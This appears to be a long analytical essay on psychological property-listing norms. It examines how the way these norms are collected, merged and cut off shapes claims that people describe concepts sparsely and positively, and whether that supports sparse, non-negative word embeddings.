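# Property-Listing Norms and the Case for Sparse, Positive Descriptions of Concepts

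## The argument from property lists to sparse, positive codes

Property-listing norms, also called feature norms, are published tables of what people write when a researcher names a concept, such as *dog* or *hammer*, and asks what it is like. Psychologists compile them to study how people represent the meanings of words. Several computer science papers since 2012 also cite them as a reason to encode each word as a long row of numbers, nearly all zero and none negative. These papers argue from how people describe things to how a machine should represent them, but the lists alone support only part of that argument.

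### From a list to a table

In the property listing task, as *Eliciting semantic properties* (Chaigneau et al., 2020) describes it, participants list what is typically true of a concept. A participant given the word *owl* might write that it has wings, has feathers, hunts at night and perhaps hoots. She wouldn't write that an owl has a liver, though she knows that it does, and it wouldn't occur to her to write that it has no wheels.

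This owl list is invented, but real lists look much like it. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, showed each concept to 30 people on a web page. They chose an opening such as "is", "has", "does" or "made of" from a menu and completed the phrase, at least five times per concept. For *turtle*, 23 of the 30 wrote that it has a shell, nine that it lays eggs and eight that it is green. Only three mentioned the beak, which every turtle has. One person wrote that a turtle is not dangerous. The number of people who write a property is its production frequency, and researchers discard properties below a chosen cut-off. Devereux and colleagues kept only those that at least two people had written.

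Once the researchers have merged different wordings of the same property, they can arrange the results as a concept-by-property matrix, with a row for each concept, a column for each property and the production frequency in each cell. Here is a toy version, with made-up counts out of 30:

| | has wings | has feathers | hunts at night | lays eggs | has a handle | made of metal | has wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
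| owl | 20 | 17 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| duck | 15 | 19 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 18 | 0 |
| bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 26 |

Ten of the table's 28 cells are non-zero, so its density is about 36%. A matrix with low density is sparse. Matrices from real property norms are far sparser than this one. One widely used set has a density of about 0.5%, calculated from figures in *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025).

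The owl and the duck share two properties, which is a considerable overlap. The hammer and the bicycle share one, and neither bird shares any with either artefact. This difference between overlap within a domain and overlap across domains matters because different authors have described the overlap in different ways.

A zero means only that too few people wrote the property, which may still be true of the concept. Owls lay eggs, but nobody in this imaginary group wrote that, so "lays eggs" gets the same zero as "has wheels".

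The table is also non-negative, meaning that no cell holds a number below zero. This is partly because the cells count people, and a count can't be negative. If ten participants wrote that a penguin cannot fly, the natural way to record their answers would be to add a column for "cannot fly" and enter 10 there, not to enter −10 under "flies". Whether people state negative facts is therefore a separate question from whether the table contains negative numbers, but the two tend to be conflated in the argument below.

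### Vectors, dimensions and dense codes

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Each row of the toy matrix is a vector, so the owl is (20, 17, 14, 0, 0, 0, 0). Each position in the list is a dimension, and the owl can be pictured as a point in a space with seven axes. Concepts with similar rows lie in similar directions from the origin. The usual measure of this similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when no position is non-zero in both. It can fall below 0, to as low as −1, only if some of the numbers are negative. In the toy matrix the cosine is about 0.81 for owl and duck, 0.27 for hammer and bicycle, and 0 for owl and hammer.

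Each dimension of this space has a name because its column comes from people's own words. The dimensions of vectors that a computer derives from text usually have no names. Schunn (1999), in *The Presence and Absence of Category Knowledge in LSA*, describes one early method, latent semantic analysis. A program counts how often words occur in the same paragraph across a large collection of texts, which produces a large table of words by words. A mathematical procedure, singular value decomposition, then reduces the table to at most a few hundred columns while preserving its main regularities. Words that appear in similar contexts end up close together, including synonyms that seldom share a paragraph. But the new columns are mixtures of the old ones, and there is no guarantee that any of them corresponds to something a person could name.

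*Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) started the argument and contains its standard illustration. In a model built with singular value decomposition, the nearest neighbours of *pear* were other fruits (mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry and melon), as they should be. But on the dimension where *pear* had its largest value, the words at the positive end were "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search", and those at the negative end included "sound", "species" and "award". *Pear* also had small positive and negative values on several hundred other dimensions, all of which were used just as much for verbs, abstract nouns and function words. A code like this, in which most dimensions are non-zero for every item, is called dense.

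A dense code can still be readable, though. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) contrasts listing norms with a data set of ratings on a small fixed set of dimensions such as "Vision" and "Audition". *Song* might score high on "Audition" and lower on "Vision". Nearly every cell in such a table holds a meaningful number, and even a low number tells us something about the word. These ratings form a dense, non-negative code, made by people, in which every dimension has a plain name. The *pear* vector was opaque because it lacked nameable dimensions, and density is at most one possible cause of that.

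### The argument as its authors gave it

Murphy and colleagues wanted word vectors that are plausible as a model of human concepts, and they raised two objections to dense codes before they mentioned the norms. First, they thought it unlikely that one compact set of dimensions could describe every domain of an adult vocabulary, since limbs belong to animals, wheels to vehicles and antennae to insects, and very specific words may need longer descriptions than generic ones. Second, they argued that people would waste storage if they kept all the negative facts about a concept, such as that dogs do not have wheels or that airplanes are not used for communication.

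Murphy and colleagues bring in the property lists only after this, with the words "and indeed". They write that in norming studies, the aggregate description of a concrete concept typically contains about 10 to 20 characteristics, "with limited overlap in features across semantic domain". They conclude that a cognitively plausible feature set (their term for the set of dimensions) should store only positive facts, include a wide range of feature types to cover all domains, and use only a small number of them for any one word. In vector terms, they say, this is a sparse, non-negative code.

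The norms thus serve to confirm a view that already had other support, but that support is thinner than the citations suggest. Murphy and colleagues cite three works, including Schunn's, for the point about economy of storage, but Schunn doesn't discuss storage. He took the properties that people most often generate for a category (for pigeons: wings, feathers, flying, greyness, cooing and living in big cities) and compared people's ratings of how central each one is with the relatedness scores from latent semantic analysis. The scores tracked how typical a property is of the category's members and captured almost nothing about centrality beyond that. This is a shortcoming of one dense model, but Schunn didn't test a sparse model for comparison, so his result can't show that density caused it. The result also has no bearing on whether negative facts are inefficient to store.

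Later authors repeated the passage with small changes. Andrews (2015), in *Compressing Word Embeddings*, reproduces it almost word for word, including the dogs and airplanes, but omits the clause about overlap and still draws the same three conclusions. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, change it more and use Pittsburgh as their example. They suggest that someone describing the city might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, and that listing what it lacks, such as the Statue of Liberty, would be redundant and inefficient. They infer that sparsity and non-negativity are desirable because they make representations interpretable.

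The argument in *SPINE* differs from the 2012 paper's in three ways. First, Murphy and colleagues claimed limited overlap across semantic domains, whereas Subramanian and colleagues claim it "between different words", a stronger claim that the example of the owl and the duck already gives reason to doubt. Second, the 2012 paper said it was inefficient to store negative facts, while *SPINE* says it is inefficient to list them, and a speaker can have excellent reasons not to mention something she knows. Finally, the 2012 conclusion was about cognitive plausibility, while the 2017 conclusion is about whether people can interpret the dimensions, and a code might well have one of these merits without the other.

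Recent work still uses a shortened form of the argument. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, cite Murphy and colleagues among others when they require vectors derived from similarity choices to be sparse and non-negative. They justify sparsity on the grounds that real-world objects are typically characterised by only a few properties, and non-negativity on the grounds that it stops dimensions from cancelling each other out. The claim about sparsity is much more plausible for the descriptions people give of objects, which are what property lists record, than for the objects themselves. An owl has a liver, a weight, a body temperature and many other attributes.

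The argument from property lists resembles one for sparse autoencoders, but the two are separate. Researchers who study language models often use sparse autoencoders, small networks that they train to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units. *Position* (2025) motivates the design by noting that a whole data set may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few. In terms of the toy matrix, this claim concerns how few rows come up in any one sentence, while the property lists concern how few columns each row fills, and either claim could be true without the other.

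### Five steps

With the variations set aside, the inference from lists to machines consists of five claims:

1. The lists that people produce for a concept are short.
2. The lists for different concepts overlap little.
3. The lists say what a thing has or does, and hardly ever what it lacks.
4. The lists have this form because people store concepts in this form.
5. Machine representations of concepts should therefore have the same form.

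Shortness is the easiest feature of the lists to check, because one can count the properties, but the count also depends on how the lists were collected and processed. An instruction to write at least five properties sets a minimum, tiredness or hurry limits how many more participants write, and the cut-off then removes some of what they wrote. A fair test compares individual lists with pooled ones and shows how the totals change with the cut-off.

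Counting how many concepts each property belongs to also gives evidence about overlap, but the counts depend heavily on which concepts the researchers included. Devereux and colleagues point out that *dandelion* was the only flower in an earlier set of norms, so "is a flower" appeared to be unique to dandelions. They added buttercups, daisies, sunflowers and pansies to their own set. A test of overlap also has to separate comparisons within a domain from comparisons between domains, since Murphy and colleagues made their claim only about comparisons between domains.

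Tests of positivity should also start with the raw lists, before the cut-off removes rare entries. But a shortage of negative statements in a list might reflect only what people find worth saying. Experiments that present participants with an absence, or ask them directly whether a concept lacks something, can show whether they have this knowledge when the task calls for it.

Unlike the earlier claims, the fourth concerns what is in people's heads, not just what they write. Counting listed properties can't establish it, because a participant might compose her list on the spot from a memory with a quite different form. Other kinds of evidence are therefore relevant. Applicability judgments, in which people answer yes or no for every pair of concept and property, show how much true information the lists leave out. Studies of categorisation, word-processing speed and patients with brain damage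 show whether the listed properties predict anything besides more lists. Similarity choices provide evidence about people's representations without relying on verbal description, but a researcher who imposes sparsity and non-negativity in analysing them can't count either as a finding.

The last claim contains a "should", so the evidence that would support it depends on the purpose. If the aim is to model the human mind, the relevant evidence is a direct comparison between a machine's dimensions and people's property lists. Murphy and colleagues concede that their vectors cannot yet model the listing task they cite in favour of them. If the aim is a code that people can read, the relevant evidence is a test of whether people can read it, and the result would hold even if human concepts turned out to be dense. If the aim is economy or good performance, the case rests on mathematics, neuroscience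 and engineering tests, none of which requires property lists.

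## How property-listing studies are run and what they count

The claims that the lists are short and overlap little both depend on counting properties. Researchers must first decide how to word the request, where one property ends and the next begins, which wordings mean the same thing, and how rare a property can be before they discard it. The existing norms come from laboratories that made these decisions differently. Chaigneau et al. propose a standard way to make them, which would make norms from different laboratories easier to compare.

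### The request

Garrard, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2001), in *Prototypicality, Distinctiveness, and Intercorrelation*, gave 20 volunteers (mean age 67) a folder of 64 sheets. Each sheet had the name of an animal, fruit, vegetable, vehicle, tool or household object at the top, a space for its category, and blanks after the stems "is", "has" and "can". The volunteers were to fill the blanks with single words or short phrases of factual knowledge, leaving out technical information and judgements of value or beauty. They had to complete at least two or three blanks per stem, or six to nine per concept, and could not return to a finished page. They completed 12 to 16 sheets in half an hour.

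The stems influence the kinds of property people write. "Is" and "has" invite descriptions and parts, and only "can" leads naturally to uses and abilities. Garrard and colleagues set the minimum for each stem partly to offset this. In their final data, 836 of the 1,657 entries are still sensory ("an eagle is large"), against 457 about actions or uses, 245 about other facts, such as where tigers live, and 119 that name a category. By contrast, Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, labelled a sample of properties from the norms of Devereux and colleagues by hand and found more encyclopaedic properties than perceptual ones. The two studies also drew the boundaries between types differently, so a statement such as "people mostly list what they can see" should be made with care.

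The norms that McRae and colleagues published in 2005 are the most widely used. About 725 people took part, and 30 people described each of the 541 concepts. According to *Domain Embeddings for Generating Complex Descriptions of Concepts in Italian Language* (2024), the form had ten blank lines for each concept and asked for different types of properties: physical, functional and other facts. Garrard's sheets set a minimum number of properties, but these ten lines set something close to a maximum, so a participant who could have written 40 true things about a duck had room for ten.

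Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell (2019), in *English semantic feature production norms*, reused McRae's instructions with small changes and printed them in full. They asked participants to work "reasonably quickly" but to list "at least a few properties for each word". The instructions include a worked example, *duck*, with 16 properties, from "is a bird" and "waddles" to "hunted by people" and "is edible". None of the 16 mentions anything a duck lacks, so every participant sees a purely positive list before writing their own.

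Vinson and Vigliocco (2008), in *Semantic feature production norms for a large set of objects and events*, gave slightly different instructions. They asked 280 students to define each word by its properties, avoid pure associations, and look for properties that "uniquely identify that word even among similar words". If the resulting lists overlap little, that is partly because the students were asked for properties that other concepts don't have.

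Time and pay also limit the lists. Vinson and Vigliocco's students described 30 to 40 words in about 45 minutes, a little over a minute for each. Devereux and colleagues planned an hour for 30 concepts. Buchanan and colleagues recruited their newest participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, at five cents a survey, and had to discard answers that people had pasted from Wikipedia. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) set the quickest task in this group, in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*. They asked 50 people on the same marketplace to type as many properties as they could for up to 75 words each, in a task meant to last 20 minutes. Anyone who saw all 75 words had 16 seconds for each. People would produce short lists under any of these conditions, however much they knew.

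### From "has four legs" to the matrix

In a study by Devereux and colleagues, five of the 30 people who described a turtle wrote that it has four legs. Laboratories differ in how they treat this answer.

McRae and colleagues treated the answer "has four legs" as two pieces of information and entered both "has four legs" and "has legs". Devereux and colleagues adopted this rule, and Garrard and colleagues did the same when a volunteer wrote that a horse has four legs. Vinson and Vigliocco separated an answer only if three English speakers all agreed that the parts kept their meaning, as in "red fruit" for an apple. They treated "has four legs", "four-legged" and "quadruped" as one property. Buchanan and colleagues counted single words, so in their norms the answer becomes "four" and "leg". The same answer can therefore add one or two properties to a concept's total, and the properties themselves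 can differ between studies.

Splitting also affects how much concepts overlap. A "has legs" column can connect a turtle, a stork and a chair, even if they have different numbers of legs.

Devereux and colleagues wrote software to do most of the splitting, and some of the splits were odd. For example, it extracted "does lay" from "lays eggs", and "does lay" had a count of 16 for *turtle* until someone removed it by hand.

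The next step is to merge different wordings of the same property. On the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain's *Property Norms* web page, the example is *apple*, for which "tastes good", "is delicious" and "is yummy" all became "is tasty". Few people would object to that. Other cases are harder, and Devereux and colleagues used a sensible test for them: if hardly anyone wrote both of two wordings for the same concept, the two probably express one idea. "Made of cloth", "made of material" and "made of fabric" came from different people, so they became one property. To find candidates across concepts, they applied latent semantic analysis to the counts themselves, reduced each property to 50 numbers, and looked for pairs with similar patterns, such as "is absorbent" and "does absorb". (A dense code thus helped to tidy a sparse table.)

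Garrard and colleagues merged properties much more freely. Their volunteers wrote that an axe can be used to kill someone, that a lorry can run someone over and that a hammer can be used as a weapon, and the researchers recorded all three as "is dangerous". They argued that without this merging, properties that one person had written for one concept would have dominated the data. They added that many of those properties only looked distinctive, since a lorry isn't the only vehicle that can run somebody over. They also accepted that they might have underestimated the number of distinctive properties.

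Suresh and colleagues, by contrast, merged only near-identical phrases, reducing about 25,000 distinct properties to about 20,000. They kept "is hairy" and "is furry" separate. They point out that merging the two makes an ape and a rabbit more alike. How much two lists overlap depends on how different two phrases must be before a researcher counts them as separate properties, and no threshold is neutral, since people can reasonably disagree about cases like hairy and furry.

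Buchanan and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how large the effect can be. They combined words with the same root, so that "leave", "leaving" and "left" became one property. When the forms are counted separately, their own 3,722 concepts have 48,925 concept-property pairs, or about 13 per concept. Combining the forms reduces the same answers to 24,449 pairs, or 6.6 per concept.

Researchers also remove qualifiers. In Garrard's data, "a bicycle is quite fast" became "a bicycle is fast", and an apple that "can be green" became one that "is green". Devereux and colleagues deleted words such as "really" and "very". This makes answers easier to match, but it discards what people wrote about how strongly or how often a property applies, and the number left in the cell doesn't directly measure either.

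Researchers also leave some answers out of the matrix. Garrard and colleagues excluded answers that named a subtype ("a saw is a fretsaw") and a few that were too personal to classify, such as the answer that a train can evoke happy memories.

### The cut-off

The largest single reduction comes after this cleaning, when researchers drop properties that only one person listed. Garrard and colleagues removed two vegetables from their set to make the fruit category more uniform, which left 62 concepts. For these, the volunteers had produced 869 different properties and 2,969 concept-property pairs, or about 48 properties per concept. The researchers then kept only what at least two people had written, which left 618 properties and 1,656 pairs, or about 27 per concept. This removed 44% of the pairs in the cleaned data, each of which only one person had written.

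A cut-off removes answers that may be one person's slip or private memory, but it also removes ordinary knowledge. For example, only one of the participants who described a turtle for Devereux and colleagues wrote that it is cold-blooded. In the same data, before the final round of merging, four people mentioned flippers. A cut-off of two keeps that property, while McRae's cut-off of five would remove it.

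Merging differently worded answers also affects which properties pass the cut-off. Four people chose "is" from the menu and typed "endangered", while two others chose the open option and wrote out that a turtle is endangered. Neither wording reaches the five people required by McRae's rule, but merging them brings the count to six, so "endangered" is kept as a property of turtles.

Devereux and colleagues set their cut-off low so that other researchers could choose a stricter one. With a cut-off of two, their 638 concepts have an average of 35.5 properties each, by Hansen and Hebart's count. With a cut-off of five, the average is 14.4 for the 415 concepts that also appear in McRae's norms. Most of the drop must come from the stricter cut-off, although the second figure also leaves out properties that name a category ("is a bird") and covers fewer concepts.

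How well Murphy and colleagues' figure of about 10 to 20 properties per concept fits the norms depends on the cut-off. It fits norms with a cut-off of five quite well, since McRae's concepts average 13.4 properties and range from 6 to 26. It is too low for norms with a cut-off of two, since Garrard's concepts average 27 and those of Devereux and colleagues average more. The figure is a fair count of the properties that at least one person in six will write down in a couple of minutes, but it would be hard to defend as the size of a concept.

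A single participant's list is much shorter than the pooled list, because people choose different things to mention. Vinson and Vigliocco reported, for each group of words, the number of different properties and the sum of their production frequencies. For animals, these are 31 and 126. Since 20 people described each word, each contributed on average about six of the properties that the researchers retained, so the pooled list is about five times as long. With a fixed cut-off of two, a larger group would usually yield a longer pooled list, since a second person would repeat more of the rare answers.

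Each participant's list is short because they stop after a few minutes or a few lines. Researchers then pool the lists and keep only the properties that enough participants gave, which keeps the pooled list short too.

### Does a concept have a number of properties?

Psychologists sometimes treat the number of listed properties as a characteristic of the concept, just as length is a characteristic of a word. Devereux and colleagues' comparison of their norms with McRae's allows a test of this. The two sets share 415 concepts, and both had 30 people describe each concept. The comparison used the same cut-off of five for both sets, and the rules for splitting were similar. On average, Devereux's British participants produced 14.4 properties per concept and McRae's participants produced 12.2.

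The counts also correspond only weakly from concept to concept, which matters more than the difference in averages. Across the 415 concepts, the correlation between the two counts was only .35. Devereux and colleagues call the sets highly correlated, and the result is far beyond chance. But the count in one set accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other (.35 squared is about .12), whereas two laboratories measuring the lengths of the same 415 words would expect to agree perfectly.

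Some of the disagreement is noise at the cut-off. Suppose one person in six would write a certain property. A group of 30 will contain five such people on average, but by the binomial formula it will contain five or more only about 58% of the time. In the other 42% of groups, the property misses the cut-off. Most concepts have several properties near this boundary, and the counts don't vary much (the standard deviation was 3.3 in both sets), so a few chance differences can easily reorder the concepts. Differences between the two populations, and in how the researchers merged synonyms, presumably add to the disagreement. The correlation alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

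Other aspects of the lists are steadier. Across the two sets, the number of properties a concept shares with at least two others correlated at .51, and the average distinctiveness of its properties correlated at .63. Buchanan and colleagues compared each concept's whole row across their own norms, McRae's, and Vinson and Vigliocco's, and found average cosines between .66 and .72, which is high for three groups of people answering different forms. People in different places seem to agree fairly well about a thing's prominent properties, such as a turtle's shell, but they agree much less about the total number, which depends on properties that few people list.

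### What density measures

Density, the share of a matrix's cells that are non-zero, seems a natural measure of how sparse the norms are. Garrard's final matrix has 62 rows and 618 columns, and 1,656 of its 38,316 cells are non-zero, a density of 4.3%. McRae's has 541 rows, 2,526 columns and 7,259 non-zero cells, a density of 0.53%, about an eighth of Garrard's.

It is tempting to conclude that McRae's participants described things eight times as sparsely. They did not. Write *N* for the number of concepts, *P* for the number of properties and *T* for the number of non-zero cells. Then

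density = *T* / (*N* × *P*).

The average number of properties per concept is *T*/*N*, and density is that average divided by the number of columns. McRae's lists are half as long as Garrard's, and McRae's data have four times as many columns. Both differences lower the density, but only the first reflects shorter descriptions.

Density can also be written as *k*/*N*, where *k* = *T*/*P* is the average number of concepts per property. The average property belongs to 2.7 concepts in Garrard's norms, 2.9 in McRae's, and 3.8 in those of Devereux and colleagues, which have a lower cut-off and additional related concepts. These averages are close, and the densities differ so much mainly because *N* rose from 62 to several hundred.

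Each column contains at least one entry, or it wouldn't be in the table, so *k* is at least 1 and the density can't fall below 1/*N*. That minimum was 25% for the toy matrix of four concepts. For McRae's 541 concepts it is 0.18%, and the actual density is about three times that. Adding concepts from new domains makes such a matrix sparser without shortening any list, so 0.5% is a poor target for a machine code with a fixed number of dimensions, where adding words doesn't add columns.

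A stricter cut-off shortens the property lists, but it can either lower or raise the density of the matrix. In Garrard's data the cut-off lowered density from 5.5% to 4.3%, because the bold merging had already left few columns with a single entry, and many of the removed answers came from columns that survived. Hansen and Hebart had GPT-3, a language model, list properties for 1,854 objects in 30 runs, then removed properties that came up in only a few of the runs for an object. This removed about a third of the non-zero cells but more than four-fifths of the columns, so density rose from 0.16% to 0.58%.

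### Overlap, by column and by concept

How much the lists overlap depends on whether one counts properties or looks at concepts. In the human part of Suresh and colleagues' data, 78% of the properties belong to just one concept, so by that count the lists hardly overlap.

In the 415-concept comparison, the average concept in the norms of Devereux and colleagues had 14.4 properties, 11 of which belonged to at least three concepts. In McRae's norms, the average concept had 12.2 properties, 8.2 of which belonged to at least three. So once the cut-off has removed rare answers, people list most of a concept's properties for at least two other concepts as well.

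The two results come from norms with different cut-offs and very different merging policies, which explains some of the contrast. But they could both be true of one matrix. A property that belongs to 50 concepts appears in 50 lists but fills only one column, the same as a property that belongs to one concept. Most columns can therefore be for properties unique to one concept, even when the rows are made up mostly of common properties.

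This counts against the broader claim about overlap in *SPINE*. It counts less against Murphy and colleagues' claim about different domains, since the concepts that share a property may well be related. Garrard's data fit that claim reasonably well, because a clustering program still separated fruit, animals and artefacts by their properties after the category names were removed. But the amount of overlap also depends on which concepts are chosen. Suresh and colleagues note that early norms often left out typical birds such as robins and sparrows in favour of penguins and ostriches, which are easier to name. A set of atypical birds will show less overlap than a set of typical ones.

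### Verbs, adjectives and abstract words

Nearly all of this evidence concerns concrete things. The machine codes that the norms are supposed to justify cover whole vocabularies, including verbs, adjectives and words for ideas, so it matters whether people describe these the same way they describe concrete things.

Vinson and Vigliocco included 71 nouns and 216 verbs for events, from kicking and throwing to suggesting and losing. Participants listed slightly fewer properties for event words than for object words. Group averages ranged from 27 to 32 properties for object words and from 22 (directions of motion) to 34 (actions with tools) for event words. In a subset of words matched for familiarity, the summed production frequency was about 122 for animals and 97 for events, or roughly six and five properties per participant.

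The pattern holds for length, but overlap is different. Vinson and Vigliocco report that more properties of events than of objects apply across quite different groups of words. For example, "involves motion" or "is intentional" fits a great many actions, while "has a tail" fits a smaller share of objects. Murphy and colleagues' claim was about concrete concepts, and this difference is a reason not to extend it beyond them.

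Vinson and Vigliocco's density figures also need caution, because they applied their cut-off to each property's total across all 456 words rather than to each cell. They dropped a property if its total production frequency was below nine. A single person's answer for a word therefore survives if the property is common elsewhere, but a property that eight people listed for one word and nobody listed for any other is dropped. This rule favors widely used properties, and the resulting matrix of 456 words by 1,029 properties has a density of about 2% to 3%, several times McRae's, although it has nearly as many rows.

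Buchanan and colleagues extended listing to adjectives, adverbs and even conjunctions. Nouns averaged 6.9 properties, verbs 5.7 and adjectives 5.8. These low totals partly reflect the cut-off, which kept only properties that at least 16% of participants had written, plus the top five for each word. This rule guarantees about five properties for nearly every word, and the averages are only slightly higher, so they are weak evidence of whether adjectives really have fewer properties than nouns.

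It is also uncertain what the single words in these norms represent. Buchanan and colleagues checked how many of their concept-property pairs also appear in free association norms, where people say the first word that comes to mind. The overlap was 52% for their own concepts, against 24% for McRae's and 15% for Vinson and Vigliocco's, whose instructions had warned against associations. Buchanan and colleagues point out that these associations are mostly weak and that including adjectives probably raises the figure. Hansen and Hebart nevertheless left the Buchanan norms out of their comparison because they regarded the entries as merely associative. When someone responds to *abandon* with "leave", it is hard to say whether she has listed a property, given a synonym or made an association.

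Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, ran a property listing study with 296 abstract words. They asked whether abstract concepts draw on the sensory and motor systems or only on verbal knowledge, so the content of the answers mattered more to them than the length of the lists. The study shows that the task can be used well beyond objects, but we would need comparable counts and cut-offs to show that abstract words have the same sparse pattern.

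### The norms side by side

The table below gives the counts after each laboratory's own processing. Densities are calculated from the published totals, with two approximations. The figure for Buchanan and colleagues covers their whole database of 4,436 concepts, including the two older sets, and is an upper limit because it counts some word forms separately. *Prediction is not Explanation* supplies the totals. Suresh and colleagues kept a random sample of about 8,200 of their 20,000 properties, so their lists would have been longer without the sampling. Language models then judged the remaining concept-property pairs, which raised the average from about 20 properties per concept to about 700.

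| Norms | People | Concepts | Answers requested | Cut-off | Properties per concept | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrard and colleagues | 20, nearly all describing every concept | 62 | at least 2 or 3 for each of 3 stems | 2 people | 27 | 4.3% |
| McRae and colleagues | about 725; 30 per concept | 541 | ten blank lines | 5 people | 13.4 | 0.53% |
| Vinson and Vigliocco | 280; 20 per word | 456 | no number set | total of 9 across all words | 22 to 34, by group of words | about 2% to 3% |
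| Devereux and colleagues | 123; 30 per concept | 638 | at least 5 | 2 people | 35.5 | 0.60% |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 30 to about 70 per concept | 3,722 | "at least a few" | 16% of people, or top five | 6.6 | at most about 0.4% |
| Suresh and colleagues | 50; at most about 5 per concept | 786 | as many as possible | none; random sample of properties | about 20 | about 0.24% |

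## What listed properties predict about categories, word processing and brain damage

Different laboratories agree fairly well about a concept's prominent properties, even though their totals differ. That agreement might reflect only shared habits of description. A better test is whether the lists predict things the task didn't measure, such as which birds seem typical, how quickly people respond to a word, and what patients can no longer do after brain damage. They predict some of these things, though often modestly. Whether people also store concepts as lists is harder to establish, because a quite different kind of store could lead to the same predictions.

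### Typical members and category averages

Most people regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed that more typical members of a category share more properties with its other members and fewer with members of other categories. In two of their six experiments, participants listed properties for category members that already had typicality ratings. Rosch and Mervis weighted each property by the number of members that shared it, then summed the weights of each member's properties to calculate its family-resemblance score. These scores correlated highly with the typicality ratings.

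Garrard and colleagues replaced the sum with an angle. They wrote each concept as a row of 618 ones and zeros, one for each property, which ignores how many people listed it. They then averaged the rows within each of six categories and measured the angle between each concept's row and its category average. A small angle means that the concept is close to the average member. A made-up example with three birds shows how the two measures work:

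| | has wings | has feathers | can fly | hunts at night | swims | Family-resemblance score | Angle to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 19° |
| owl | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 23° |
| penguin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 34° |
| average | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | | |

All three birds have wings and feathers, so each of those properties has a weight of 3. Two birds can fly, so flying has a weight of 2 and the robin scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The owl scores 9 because "hunts at night", which neither of the other birds does, adds 1. Longer lists therefore tend to get higher sums, and a list's length depends heavily on how researchers collect it. When measured by the angle, the robin is closest to the average, because the owl's extra property moves its row away from the others.

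A year after the listing task, 18 of Garrard's volunteers sorted the concepts into four bands, from highly typical to very atypical of their categories, and rated their familiarity. The angle between a concept and its category's average correlated with typicality at −.38, and at −.41 after the researchers controlled for familiarity. The negative sign fits Rosch and Mervis's proposal, since typical members should lie at small angles to the average. But a correlation of −.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in typicality. The angle correlated more strongly with familiarity (−.49), so it may partly measure how well people know a thing.

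Clustering concepts by their listed properties also recovered the categories. The program that separated fruit, animals and artefacts in Garrard's data soon also separated land animals, birds and vehicles. In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004) repeated the analysis but measured overlap as the number of properties two concepts share divided by the number listed for at least one of them. They found the same three broad groups.

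The task may have contributed to this result. Garrard's volunteers wrote down each thing's category before its properties, which could have prompted them to list properties shared by the category's members. But Rogers and colleagues point to three other sets of norms with similar broad divisions, so naming the category first is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The lists therefore contain information about categories, but neither result shows that people store it in a sparse, non-negative form. Rotating all the rows together doesn't change the angles, distances or overlaps between them. For example, rotating the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every value is now non-zero and one is negative, but the rows are still at right angles. Rotating all 62 of Garrard's rows together in their 618 dimensions would likewise leave every typicality correlation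 and cluster unchanged, so a dense code with negative values would predict typicality as well as the lists do.

### Living things, artefacts and selective loss

Some people with brain damage lose much more knowledge of living things than of artefacts, and a smaller number show the opposite pattern. In 1984 the neuropsychologists Warrington and Shallice proposed that people tell living things apart mainly by their sensory properties and artefacts mainly by their functions. Damage to visual knowledge would then affect animals and fruit most. Farah and McClelland later built a network based on this idea, with properties taken from dictionary definitions. The network had 7.7 sensory properties for every functional one for living things, and 1.4 for nonliving things.

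Garrard's lists show a much smaller contrast, with ratios of sensory to functional properties of 2.03 to 1 for living things and 1.62 to 1 for nonliving things. Even this contrast depends on which properties count as functional. Caramazza and Shelton, who criticised the network, wanted to compare sensory properties with all other facts, such as where an animal lives. Garrard's totals then give ratios of 1.18 to 1 for living things and 1.20 to 1 for nonliving things.

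Warrington and Shallice's proposal was mainly about the properties that distinguish similar things, so the overall ratios don't fully test it. Garrard and colleagues called a property distinctive if people listed it for at most half of a category's members, and shared if they listed it for more. Nonliving things had more distinctive functional properties, as the proposal predicts, but living things did not have more distinctive sensory properties. Living things did have more shared properties of every type, and more distinctive facts that were neither sensory nor functional, which the researchers say no theory had predicted.

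Other theories of selective loss depend on which properties occur together. If animals with eyes nearly always have ears, a damaged system might use one property to restore the other. In Garrard's data, most pairs of properties were almost unrelated. The average correlation was .13 for living things and .10 for nonliving things, and about 90% of the correlations were not statistically significant. Significant correlations were most common among the shared properties of living things, such as having eyes, having ears, seeing and hearing. Links between an artefact's distinctive form and its function, such as being sharp and being used for cutting, did not dominate the data, although some theorists had expected these links to be strong.

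The averages are low partly because the lists are short. If one property is listed for only one of 30 concepts, and a second property for only one other concept, their correlation is −1/29, or about −.03. Unlisted properties count as absent, so the correlations describe which properties people mention together, and may understate how regularly those properties occur together in the world.

Garrard and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the lists could explain why patients more often lose knowledge of living things than of artefacts. Naming an object presumably requires knowledge that distinguishes it from similar objects, and a larger proportion of properties are distinctive for artefacts than for living things. If damage removed properties at random, enough distinctive ones might remain to name a hammer but not a zebra. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't explain why some patients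 lose more knowledge of artefacts. The explanation also requires an assumption that the typicality results did not, that damage can remove properties one by one. This comes close to assuming that people store properties separately.

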